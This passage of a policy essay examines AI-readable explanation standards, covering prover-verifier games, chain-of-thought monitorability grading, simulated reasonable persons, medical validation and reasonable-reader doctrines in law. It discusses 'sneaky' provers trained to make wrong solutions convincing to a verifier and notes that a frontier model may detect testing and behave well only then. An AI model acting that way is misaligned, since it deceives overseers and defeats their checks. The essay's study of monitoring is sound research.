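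The obvious check is to leave the explanation blank. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), which concerns structural shortcuts in the data used for scoring, includes such a comparison. Suppose an AI predicts 80% of the tool's decisions correctly with an explanation and 78% without one. The explanation accounts for two percentage points, and a provider that advertised the 80% would be misleading its auditors. Comparison with people is also useful, and *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) uses crowdsourced human evaluators as well as automated scores.

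### Weak models that check strong ones

A second method tests whether a reader can tell a right answer from a wrong one. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large language model (the prover) to write solutions to grade-school maths problems that a much smaller model (the verifier) could check.

Training rewards the prover for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. The verifier trains on both kinds of solution, and the cycle repeats. Real models only approximate the ideal, in which the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them (completeness) and rejects every wrong solution that a similar prover could write (soundness).

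Kirchner and colleagues also tested people, giving contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training the prover only to get correct answers helped it solve more problems but made its solutions hard to follow. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility* reports that evaluators made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones. After several rounds of training against the small verifier, the helpful prover solved substantially more problems than it had before training, and contractors could judge its solutions about as well as its earlier ones.

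Writing solutions for a weak AI reader also made them easier for people, which surprised Kirchner and colleagues. This is encouraging evidence for using an AI as a stand-in for human readers, but it comes from short maths problems with known answers, and people judged the sneaky solutions in a pilot study with design flaws.

This legibility reduced accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the prover trained to be checkable solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the one trained only to be correct. The paper proposes training a solver only to get the right answer, and a separate translator to rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it. When the solver is wrong, training penalises the translator for making the answer too convincing.

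On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time, the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, and Kim and Lee's version of the older method was right 22.3% of the time. Kim and Lee caution that the older method may have done badly partly because its prover couldn't reason before writing its solution. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

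Another limitation is that the translation has to reach the solver's answer but doesn't have to describe how the solver reached it. Kirchner and colleagues likewise distinguish checking whether a solution is right from explaining the model's reasoning. A valid proof is enough for a maths problem, but a well-argued case against a rejected applicant may have nothing to do with why the hiring tool gave him a low score. In the credit-score case, the Court of Justice required an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", which a translator of this kind can't supply.

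### Grading written reasoning

An AI can also grade a model's written reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) provides instructions for a language model to score this reasoning from 0 to 4 on two scales. Legibility measures whether a person can follow the text, and coverage measures whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the final answer.

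For a right triangle with sides of 3 and 4, a model might write only that it must compute the square root of 25. Under the instructions, this scores 4 for legibility and 2 for coverage, because it is clear but skips the derivation. A complete derivation in German, in reply to an English question, scores 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

Emmons and colleagues graded five models on difficult questions that the models had answered correctly, first using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader and then Gemini 2.5 Flash. The scores below are percentages of the maximum.

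| Model graded | Legibility (Pro) | Legibility (Flash) | Coverage (Pro) | Coverage (Flash) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 99.9 | 97.9 | 98.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7 | 99.6 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 97.8 | 98.1 | 97.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 93.6 | 95.3 | 94.0 |

Unlike most laws, the instructions specify the reader as a "typical, unaided human". But it is hard to believe that such a person could follow nearly all of this reasoning, since the questions included graduate-level science. The grader seems mostly to have checked that the text was coherent and in the right language. For coverage, the paper describes a reader with as much expertise as the user who set the task, who suits these questions better.

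The evidence that people would agree with the grades is also thin. Emmons and colleagues tried the grader on versions of one chemistry solution that they had damaged by hand, and refined the instructions until the scores were as expected. They then scrambled or cut many other texts automatically and confirmed that scores fell. These tests show that the grader detects gibberish and missing steps, but no panel of people graded the same reasoning. They present the method as a first version for tracking changes, and advise developers not to train models on the scores.

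Roytburg and colleagues judged reasoning with a task instead of a grader's opinion. They gave a weak model the first part of a stronger model's reasoning and asked it to finish the problem, then repeated this with longer and longer portions. Their main measure is the weak model's accuracy averaged over these portions, so reasoning scores well if it helps the weak model early and keeps helping. They applied this measure to 84,396 pieces of reasoning by 12 models, on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles.

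GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models but came eleventh on this measure, even though Emmons and colleagues' grader had given it near-perfect marks. The two studies used partly different questions and measured different things, but a plausible explanation is that Gemini can fill in a skipped step without detecting that it is missing, which a small model can't do. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the grader's capabilities implicitly define which steps a model may skip.

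More accurate models tended to help weak readers less, but the correlation was modest (−0.39), and Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the most accurate, ranked first for helping them. The two main weak readers, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, produced very similar rankings (rank correlation 0.90). Roytburg and colleagues checked that early leaks of the answer did not explain the result. However, they measured usefulness to weak AI models, not to people.

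### Simulated reasonable persons

Some courts already ask ChatGPT what ordinary people understand, according to the University of Melbourne's *Chatbot of the Common People*. Arbel repeated three published experiments, with nearly 10,000 simulated decisions, to test whether language models judge reasonableness as ordinary people do.

Arbel changed one detail of the story at a time and compared the shift in the model's answers with the shift in people's answers. Asking a model directly what is reasonable would be a poor test, because it might recite a textbook or give the answer the questioner seems to want. Arbel treated each new session, which has no memory of earlier ones, as a separate participant. In about half of the sessions, the model played an invented person with a stated age, education, income and political leaning.

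In the first experiment, Jaeger (2021) found that people judge carelessness by what others do, not by whether a precaution is worth its cost. Their negligence ratings, on a 21-point scale, rose by 4.98 points when 90% of others took the precaution instead of 10%. The ratings rose by only 1.1 points when the precaution was worth its cost, a difference that could easily be chance. What others did also mattered more than cost to the simulated people, but both effects were much larger, at 9.71 and 4.41 points.

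In the second experiment, a shopper buys something to earn reward points. People think a lie about the points matters more to him than a lie about what the product is. Yet they also think he consented more fully when the lie was about the points, which is the opposite of what legal doctrine would suggest. Seven of eight models reproduced this pattern, although they attributed much less consent overall than people did.

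The third concerned a hidden $2.99 fee. Like the public, all eight models thought a court would probably enforce the fee, were less inclined to say the customer had consented to it, and were least inclined to say it was fair. Five of the eight were closer to laypeople than to legally trained respondents, only slightly more than the four expected by chance.

Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what matters to people than at estimating how much it matters. They also lean towards majority views and go out of date as attitudes change, so Arbel wants courts to use them as "adjuncts, not arbiters".

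A larger comparison supports that caution. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models for reasonable quantities in 25 legal situations, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. They also surveyed 500 people, about half of whom answered the same questions, while the others gave ideal quantities. Patel and colleagues conclude that the models broadly track human judgement and that no typical answer is wildly different. That seems generous, since the median person would let the government detain an immigrant for 10 days before deportation, and the median model answer was 90. The models also let employers bar former staff from working for competitors for 12 months, compared with six months for people.

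The models' answers were closer to those of white, male, older and more educated people, but only slightly. They also varied much less than people's answers. Almost every model gave the landlord 24 hours, as if the law set a fixed number. This uniformity is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use simulated applicants to estimate what share of readers will understand a notice, because a thousand who think alike provide little more information than one.

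None of these experiments tested comprehension, either. One of Arbel's invented people is a 61-year-old woman with a high-school education. A model can imitate her politics, but it can still explain what a false positive is. To stand in for her in a comprehension test, it would have to misinterpret a letter where she would. Reproducing people's moral judgements is not evidence that it can.

Arbel's suggestion that regulators test draft disclosures on simulated readers is still sensible, particularly for choosing between two drafts. If the simulated readers consistently misread one draft, the drafter should probably change it, but their approval of the other doesn't show that the public will understand it.

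### Shared mistakes and moving standards

An AI reader may miss the same errors that the system makes. Kirchner and colleagues found that training worked well when the verifier had roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to read, and the verifier stopped becoming more robust. They suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, although poor training settings may also explain the result.

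The best AI reader may therefore be neither the strongest available nor one from the same family as the system. Emmons and colleagues changed graders to check for favouritism, but both graders were Gemini models, so the check can't rule out that Gemini's reasoning is easy for Gemini models to follow. A grader from another company would be a better test, though not a fully independent one, because different companies' models gave similar answers in Patel and colleagues' study.

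Replacing the reader can also change the standard. In the table above, changing the grader lowered Qwen3's legibility score from 97.3% to 93.6%. If a regulator had set the pass mark at 95%, the same reasoning would have passed with one grader and failed with the other. The stable rankings that Roytburg and colleagues found don't solve this, because a legal requirement needs a pass mark as well as a ranking.

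A regulator can prevent such shifts by fixing the model version, preferably of a model with downloadable weights, since a company can withdraw a model it only offers online. But a fixed reader gradually becomes a worse match for the tools overseers use and, if it simulates the public, for what people think. The regulator would have to replace it occasionally, run the old and new readers side by side, and compare both with people again before changing the pass mark.

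Even a perfectly stable AI reader can't act for the people many of these rules protect. If an AI certifies that the hiring tool's explanations are clear, the recruiter is no better able to overrule a bad score, and the applicant still doesn't know what to contest. An AI's understanding is enough when the AI is the one that has to act, for example by holding back an unclear report until a person has looked at it. When a rule depends on a person acting, AI readers are most useful for rejecting bad explanations with little effort. If a capable model can't use a document to predict the system's behaviour, a recruiter probably can't either, but she may also be unable to use a document that the model can.

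## The case for testing results instead of understanding

Any rule that requires AI systems to be understandable assumes that understanding a system protects people from it. Some doctors and philosophers doubt this. They would mostly drop the requirement that someone understand the system, and instead test how often it is right, for whom it fails, and whether people are better off when it is used.

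In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that rigorous validation is a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations of medical AI. They caution against requiring AI in clinics to be explainable. Internal validation tests a model on cases held back from the data used to build it, and external validation tests it on cases from elsewhere, such as another hospital.

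### Medicine often works without explanations

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood since the mid-twentieth century, and it is still uncertain why it works. Patients had good reason to trust both drugs because the drugs worked.

A convincing but wrong theory can also do harm. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the chest muscle beneath it, because they believed that taking more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. They understood this theory well, but trials eventually showed that women lived just as long after smaller operations.

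Requiring understandable models can lead to deaths when an opaque model is more accurate. Suppose an opaque model misses 5 of every 100 cancers and the best understandable model misses 8. A hospital that has to use the understandable model will miss 3 more of every 100 cancers, so the requirement should give its patients something valuable in return.

*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) warns that people find it hard not to read an explanation as a statement about causes. A doctor may then trust a poor model because its explanation matches her beliefs, or reject a good one because its explanation doesn't. The paper argues for basing trust on validation and on impact studies, which measure whether a model improves the decisions that doctors and patients make together.

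A regulator could treat the hiring tool in the same way. It would approve the tool for a stated task, test whether removing a career break from a CV changes the score, and repeat the test after every update. If the tool failed, a person would reassess the applicants it had rejected. Nobody would need to understand how the tool works, but the approach would still need a reference overseer who could understand the test report, which is easier to understand than the tool itself.

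### Explanations chosen by an interested party

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to distrust explanations even when readers understand them. Engineers debugging their own model want its explanations to be right, but a bank that has refused someone a loan has a different interest, because the applicant might use the explanation to challenge the refusal.

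The bank doesn't have to lie, since it can choose from many plausible explanations. Some methods estimate how much each input, such as income or age, influenced a decision. But for a complicated model there is no single correct way to divide up that influence, so each method relies on its own assumptions. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to the same model's prediction about the same person and got markedly different answers.

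The bank also chooses the method's settings, the model, and often the group of people the method compares the applicant with. Each choice can change the explanation. In one test, two models made the same prediction about diabetes 94% of the time, yet their explanations differed even for a patient for whom their predictions matched. In another, the explanations of a breast cancer model with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same kind of model trained on random labels.

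Other methods report a change that would have reversed the decision, such as a higher income. On a standard credit dataset with 20 inputs, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 such changes for each person. A bank that followed the Court of Justice's suggestion and told people how far different data would have changed their result could therefore choose from many true statements.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations are useless to an outside examiner. To check an explanation, she has to be able to submit cases to the model and see its decisions, and with that access she can look for discrimination directly.

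That is mostly right about examiners, but applicants have no such access. A rule could also remove much of the bank's discretion by specifying which changes it must report. For the hiring tool, these might include removing a career break and correcting any fact the applicant disputes. A rule could also require a model simple enough to inspect. Bordt and colleagues expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research testing this where the parties' interests conflict.

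### Justification instead of technical explanation

Górski (2026) agrees in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that explanation software serves applicants badly, but wants companies to give them better reasons. The paper concerns credit scoring and the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, which entitles people to a clear and comprehensible explanation when their creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing.

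A lender giving a technical explanation might tell a borrower that his age contributed 40% towards refusing the loan. Górski argues that methods which produce such figures mainly serve developers, who use them to improve models. Consumers need knowledge they can act on, which the raw figures don't provide, so the right to an explanation should include a justification.

The argument borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reached a conclusion and the reasons that support it. We expect a judge to argue from the facts and the law to her decision, not to provide a record of which neurons fired while she was making it. Górski wants a bank to justify its decisions in much the same way, using the facts of the case and the relevant laws and contract terms. If the bank wrote that it had refused a loan because of an unpaid debt, for example, the borrower could answer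 with proof that he had paid it.

This is a good account of what an applicant needs, but it creates a risk that a bank could write a persuasive justification that had nothing to do with the score. Górski suggests that language models could help write these justifications. A judge's reasons matter partly because a higher court can overturn her decision if they are bad. A bank should similarly have to reconsider a refusal if its reasons turn out to be false. Someone also needs to check that the stated reasons decided the case, as the Court of Justice requires with the words "actually applied". Górski's broad reading of the right allows for such a check, because it includes technical explanations as well as justifications.

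### Experiments with apartments and X-rays

Whether explanations help people make better decisions is partly an empirical question. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) recruited 3,800 laypeople for four experiments on predicting apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, and only the presentation varied. In the first experiment, the model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and people either saw its formula or didn't.

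People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so in that sense they understood it. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-fact model with its formula hidden, even though following the model would have made them more accurate.

The model also badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, because its formula added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd layout. In a later experiment, a short warning that the layout was unusual improved people's estimates and removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula.

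Clinicians did little better at catching errors in a randomised study by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. In the study, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. They first diagnosed two cases without AI, with 73.0% accuracy, and then six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations of the predictions.

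| AI help | Change in accuracy from 73.0%, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The explanations were heat maps that highlighted the parts of a chest X-ray the model had relied on. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. Pneumonia is a lung disease, so the highlighted bone should have been a warning of the bias.

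With the biased models, heat-map explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 to a gain of 7.2. The heat maps may have helped, but clinicians who saw them were still clearly less accurate than they had been without any AI.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a similar result for accurate AI. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and explanations. The last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, so the rest of this literature is fairly weak evidence for either side.

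### What happens across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two groups' average scores by the typical spread of individual scores and corrects for small samples.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference, and the team suggested that researchers might emphasize them less.

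Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. In one set of experiments, people alone correctly judged whether hotel reviews were real or fake 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. For pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task know better when to overrule the AI. If so, knowledge of the task may help an overseer more than an explanation of the model.

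The same researchers have since partly revised their finding on explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI still did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they still did worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). But this time, the improvement over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

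Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory and warn that it doesn't establish causes. Experiments with explanations may also differ from the others in their tasks, participants or AI systems. Still, the earlier null result came mostly from older kinds of AI and doesn't settle the matter for language models.

### Better decisions without better judgement

An explanation can improve people's accuracy without helping them tell good advice from bad. Consider a yes-or-no decision in which the AI is right with probability *a*. Let *r* be the share of right predictions that people follow and *w* the share of wrong predictions that they follow. People are correct when they follow a right prediction or overrule a wrong one, so their accuracy is:

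*ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*)

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and an explanation makes people follow both its right and its wrong predictions 10 percentage points more often. Their accuracy rises by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points, although they have become no better at spotting mistakes. If the explanation instead makes them follow right predictions 2 points more often and wrong ones 8 points more often, their accuracy doesn't change, but they accept more of the AI's errors.

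*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found something like this second pattern. Explanations written by language models made people rely on AI predictions more, but much of the increase came from reliance on wrong predictions, and accuracy didn't meaningfully change. This result was also exploratory, but it is a good reason for experimenters to report reliance on right and wrong predictions separately.

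Some studies that favour explanations can't show whether the explanations helped people judge the AI's advice or only persuaded them to follow it. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the advice was correct, so either effect would have improved accuracy. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, a study of laypeople reading radiology reports, is better evidence for explanations. It reports that when both the person and the AI were wrong at first, people moved to the right answer after seeing the explanation of the AI's mistake.

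These results differ partly because the experiments tested different things. When an explanation fails to help, the cause may be the explanation, the reader or the task. A heat map that highlights bones doesn't show that the model is estimating age, and a plain sentence saying so might have alerted more clinicians. An engineer who knew that models often learn such shortcuts might have needed only the heat map. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also concludes that the value of AI support depends on the task. Its first study separated the effects of the prediction and the explanation by revealing them in stages.

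The apartment experiments include a case where transparency worked. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had read the model's formula and noticed how heavily it weighted bathrooms, so they could create an apartment that the model would misprice. The formula helped experts look for faults in the model, even though it distracted laypeople who were pricing a single apartment.

### What tests can miss

Testers can only test for conditions they think of. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a very large number of variables. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of death. The model could do well on past records and then fail if the pattern of priests' visits changed. Few testers would have thought to vary this pattern, so an explanation can be useful just by telling them what to test.

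Average results can also hide a serious problem. If a model is right for 60% of patients in a group that makes up 1% of the total, and for 95% of all other patients, its overall accuracy is 94.65%. A test on 1,000 patients would include about ten people from that group, with about four errors among them and about fifty among everyone else. Testers would probably miss the problem unless they had a reason to examine the group.

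The results of some systems are hard to observe. A hospital eventually learns, for most of its patients, whether they had pneumonia, but an employer never finds out how well the applicants it rejected would have done the job. A frontier model that detects when it is being tested is even harder to assess, because its good behaviour in a test may not continue afterwards.

The comparison with medicine is also weaker for decisions about people's rights. A patient and her doctor both want the drug to work, and she can usually refuse it. A rejected job applicant didn't choose the hiring tool, and its owner may not want him to complain. If the tool was wrong about him, its good test results don't give him a reason for the rejection that he could contest.

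### What would settle the disagreement

Ghassemi and colleagues recommend validation "in the absence of suitable explainability methods", so a method that worked should change their minds. The best evidence would be a randomised trial with the system's intended users, in which some predictions were faulty and the users weren't warned about the faults. One group would get predictions and the model's tested accuracy, and the other would also get explanations. If the second group overruled more wrong predictions without overruling more right ones, the trial would show that the explanations helped those users with that system.

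People who want explanations for safety reasons could accept a different trial. Two teams of auditors would examine copies of a model with several hidden shortcuts, like the priest's visit, but only one team could see explanations or the model's internals. If the team using only tests found the shortcuts as quickly, the safety argument for explanations would be much weaker.

A trial could compare how often wrongful refusals are corrected when applicants receive reasons and when every applicant automatically gets a fresh review. If automatic review corrected just as many, applicants would not need reasons for that purpose. But some people believe that anyone with power over others owes them reasons, however accurate the decisions are, and such a trial could not refute that moral claim.

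## How capable the imagined reader should be

Even a regulator who only tests results needs a test report that someone can understand, and must decide how capable to assume that reader is. "An experienced auditor" could mean a typical member of the profession or one of its best. "An ordinary applicant" might read a rejection letter twice or skim it on a phone. Calibration means setting how much knowledge, care and ability the imagined reader has. Lawyers have argued about it in several areas of law because it can determine whether a document passes.

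### Average or ideal

A "reasonable" reader could be average or ideal. A survey can measure what the average reader knows, but an ideal reader may be more careful than anyone surveyed.

Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, tested whether ordinary people have the average or the ideal in mind when they judge what is reasonable. In the first of three experiments, 48 people gave a reasonable amount for each of twenty everyday things, such as hours of television a day. Tobia compared their answers with the average and ideal amounts that other people had given in an earlier study. In the second experiment, 59 people judged the same twenty things while imagining they were jurors.

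The third experiment used thirteen quantities closer to real legal disputes. Each of its 217 participants estimated the average, the ideal, the reasonable or the legally reasonable amount, and only the last group had to think like jurors. These are some of the mean answers:

| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Reasonable | Legally reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 17.1 | 6.9 | 11.0 | 9.6 |
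| Interest rate for a loan (%) | 9.2 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Hours' notice before a landlord enters | 28.1 | 35.5 | 32.4 | 30.9 |
| Share of available medical details a patient wants (%) | 58.6 | 75.4 | 62.9 | 68.0 |
| Share of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety (%) | 12.8 | 22.2 | 31.6 | 18.5 |

The reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal for 17 of the 20 everyday things, and for 18 of them when people imagined being jurors. For the legal quantities it did so in 11 cases out of 13, with or without the jury framing. (One exception is the carmaker, whose reasonable spending on safety was somehow higher than the ideal.)

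Averages and ideals together usually predicted the reasonable amounts better than either did alone. The evidence for this was weakest for the legal quantities without the jury framing, where the ideal accounted for nearly all the predictive power and the average was not a significant predictor at the strict threshold Tobia used.

Tobia concludes that reasonableness is a hybrid of what is common and what is good. The results fit that conclusion, but they don't show that any individual blends the two, because Tobia compared the mean answers of groups. If half of the participants had answered with the average and half with the ideal, the mean would also have landed in between. A company that has to write a reasonable notice can aim at a blended standard, but it can't satisfy two camps that want different things.

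In Jaeger's experiments, people judged carelessness by what others do, which also suggests that reasonableness depends partly on what is common. Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, interprets the research as a whole as favouring an intermediate standard over both cost-benefit analysis and a demanding moral test.

*Reasonableness on the Clapham Omnibus* reports three studies suggesting that laypeople's judgements of reasonableness depend on how things turned out. If so, people may think a warning reasonable until someone gets hurt. A company can't know the outcome when it writes the warning, which is a good reason to decide in advance how capable the imagined reader should be.

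### What people do and what they ought to do

In *The Reasonable Person* (2012), Alan Miller and Ronen Perry argue that observations of what people do or believe can't define the reasonable person. In their view, the definition has to rest on a moral commitment, such as maximising welfare or respecting everyone's equal freedom. The case for this conclusion runs roughly as follows:

1. Negligence law tells people how they ought to behave and makes them pay if they fall short.
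2. Common behaviour can't establish how people ought to behave, since a whole community can be careless. The tugboat owners who did without radios were ordinary members of their industry.
3. Common beliefs can't establish it either. A community can be wrong about what care it owes, and its members disagree, so someone has to decide whose beliefs count and how to combine them.
4. A survey can't supply the reasons for those decisions. The standard therefore rests on a value judgement, whether or not the court admits it.

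Combining different people's beliefs is hard. Three neighbours, for example, might disagree about whether Menlove should have dismantled his hayrick. The first thinks he should have, because the rick was dangerous and a dangerous rick has to come down. The second agrees that it was dangerous but thinks a warning to the cottagers would have been enough. The third agrees that a dangerous rick has to come down but thinks this one was safe.

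Two of the three neighbours believe the rick was dangerous, and two believe dangerous ricks have to come down, but two also believe Menlove could leave it standing. A court would therefore hold him careless if it counted votes on the reasons, but not if it counted votes on the conclusion. It could not work out which votes to count by collecting more data about the neighbours.

Still, the argument proves less than Miller and Perry conclude. It shows that a court needs a moral reason for relying on what people do, but such reasons exist. People can foresee a standard that is close to common practice, and it may be unfair to condemn someone for missing a standard that hardly anybody meets. A court that adopts the average for these reasons makes a value judgement and also defines the reasonable person by observation. Tobia's defence of the hybrid standard has the same structure, since it relies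 partly on the view that legal words should keep their ordinary meaning.

Facts about actual people also matter more in setting a standard for readers than for defendants. If a court demands more care than most farmers take, farmers can take more care. But a job applicant who doesn't understand a letter still won't understand it after a court declares that a reasonable person would. An ideal standard also requires more of a defendant but less of a company, because an ideal reader needs very little explanation.

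The remaining value judgement is how many readers a rule may leave without an explanation they can understand. If a company writes for the median applicant, up to half of applicants may struggle with the letter. If it writes for someone less able than nine-tenths of them, far fewer will struggle, but the letter may become longer or leave out detail that the others could use. A survey can measure these effects, but the rule-maker still has to decide which are acceptable.

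### High or low by field

With expert readers, the difficulty is that the ordinary level of skill varies between fields. US courts have factors for assessing it, including the GPAC factors, but Meara (2002) complained in *Just Who Is the Person Having Ordinary Skill in the Art?* that the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, had given hardly any guidance on how to use them.

Burk and Lemley (2002), in *Is Patent Law Technology-Specific?*, argue that the Federal Circuit had come to treat two industries in opposite ways. In software cases, it required very little disclosure. Applicants could give a general account of what the program did, without providing code, flow charts or a detailed description. In *Northern Telecom v. Datapoint*, for example, the patent covered a method of entering, checking and storing data at a special terminal. A trial court held parts of it invalid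 for inadequate disclosure, but the Federal Circuit reversed, reasoning that the invention lay in the combination of steps and not in the details of the program.

In biotechnology cases, the same court demanded much fuller descriptions. It also tended to find inventions non-obvious, even when earlier work contained a clear plan for making them.

Both patterns follow from the level of skill a court assumes, since a more capable reader needs less explanation but finds more inventions obvious. Burk and Lemley suggest the court seemed to believe programmers were extremely skilled and biotechnologists knew very little about their own field.

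They complain that the court formed its picture of each industry in early cases and that precedent preserved it while the industries changed. They don't object to different levels for different industries. They probably overstate the point about software a little. In the 2001 case about locating boreholes, a software description did fail because it left too much to the reader.

Wagner (2003), in *Of Patents and Path Dependency*, replies that a flexible standard ought to produce different results for different technologies. The reply depends on whether courts set the level for each invention or for a whole industry. Wagner compares a data-management program, from a mature area of software, with a machine-learning program, from an area that was still immature in 2003. A court that set the level for each invention would demand more explanation of the machine-learning program, while one that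 set a single level for the software industry would treat the two alike.

Burk and Lemley want courts to adapt some patent rules to particular industries. Wagner thinks judging each invention separately is better policy and a better description of what courts do. The odd results in biotechnology could come from factual mistakes, confusion between questions of law and fact, or the unusual circumstances of the few decisions that dominate the field. If the Federal Circuit misjudged two industries as badly as Burk and Lemley say, Wagner argues, that is a reason not to have judges adapt rules to industries.

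Wagner also doubts their claim that the assumed level of skill determines how broad patents are. A less skilled reader forces an applicant to disclose more, which tends to narrow the patent. But that reader also finds fewer inventions obvious, so the applicant can claim things closer to earlier work, which tends to broaden the patent. The net effect depends on which of these is larger.

The historical dispute is hard to settle because a few dozen judicial opinions can't show what the judges assumed about whole industries. Wagner's argument about method is more convincing, and it applies directly to AI. Comparing a hiring tool's error rates for men and women takes routine statistics, while working out from a frontier model's internals whether it detects that it is being tested belongs to a young and difficult field. If a rule assumed the same skill for all "AI experts", a provider could explain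 too little about the model's internals or have to explain too much about the error rates.

### One imagined person or several

In a 1967 case about beehive hinges, a US court had to decide whether the skilled person was a beekeeper or a fastener expert. It chose the fastener expert because the question was whether the hinge was obvious. If the question had been whether the patent explained the hinge well enough to use, the beekeeper might have been a better choice.

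Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen (2022), in *The Ghost in the Patent System*, believe that courts should make such distinctions deliberately. To study how courts use the skilled person, they first found 7,053 US opinions that mentioned patents and some version of the phrase, then trained coders to read a random 690 of them. More than a third of the 690 used the skilled person for more than one legal question. But when courts dealt with both obviousness and disclosure, they didn't explicitly distinguish between the two readers.

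Courts also said very little about who the skilled person was. Of 500 opinions that the coders examined for depth, 318 decided something about the skilled person, and most of those gave little or no reasoning or evidence. For example, in a 1965 case about interferon, the court was "more than satisfied" that a skilled person could use the patented process, but it didn't define that person or explain how he would use it. Opinions on more complex inventions were no more thorough.

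Appeals rarely depended on how the lower court had treated the skilled person. Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen read the parties' briefs in 101 appeals and found only 12 briefs that argued about the substance of that treatment. Appeals courts reversed a lower court's factual findings about the skilled person in 4.5% of the appeals in which they ruled on such matters, and its legal definition of that person in less than 1%.

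Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen would replace the single figure with three:

- For obviousness, a researcher who belongs to a community that tries to innovate, and who has its unwritten know-how as well as its published knowledge.
- For disclosure, a user of the invention who is outside that community and has less of its unwritten know-how. Patents would therefore have to explain more.
- For deciding what a patent covers, a reader who can follow and explain technical results but might not be able to carry out the experiments.

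Holbrook and Janis (2024), in *How the Supreme Court Ghosted the PHOSITA* ("person having ordinary skill in the art"), doubt the measurement because a judge may weigh days of conflicting evidence about the skilled person and report the result in one sentence, which the study would record as shallow. They also doubt the remedy. They see no clear line between scientists who innovate and scientists who reproduce other people's work, since many do both, and they can't imagine a jury distinguishing between two slightly different skilled people.

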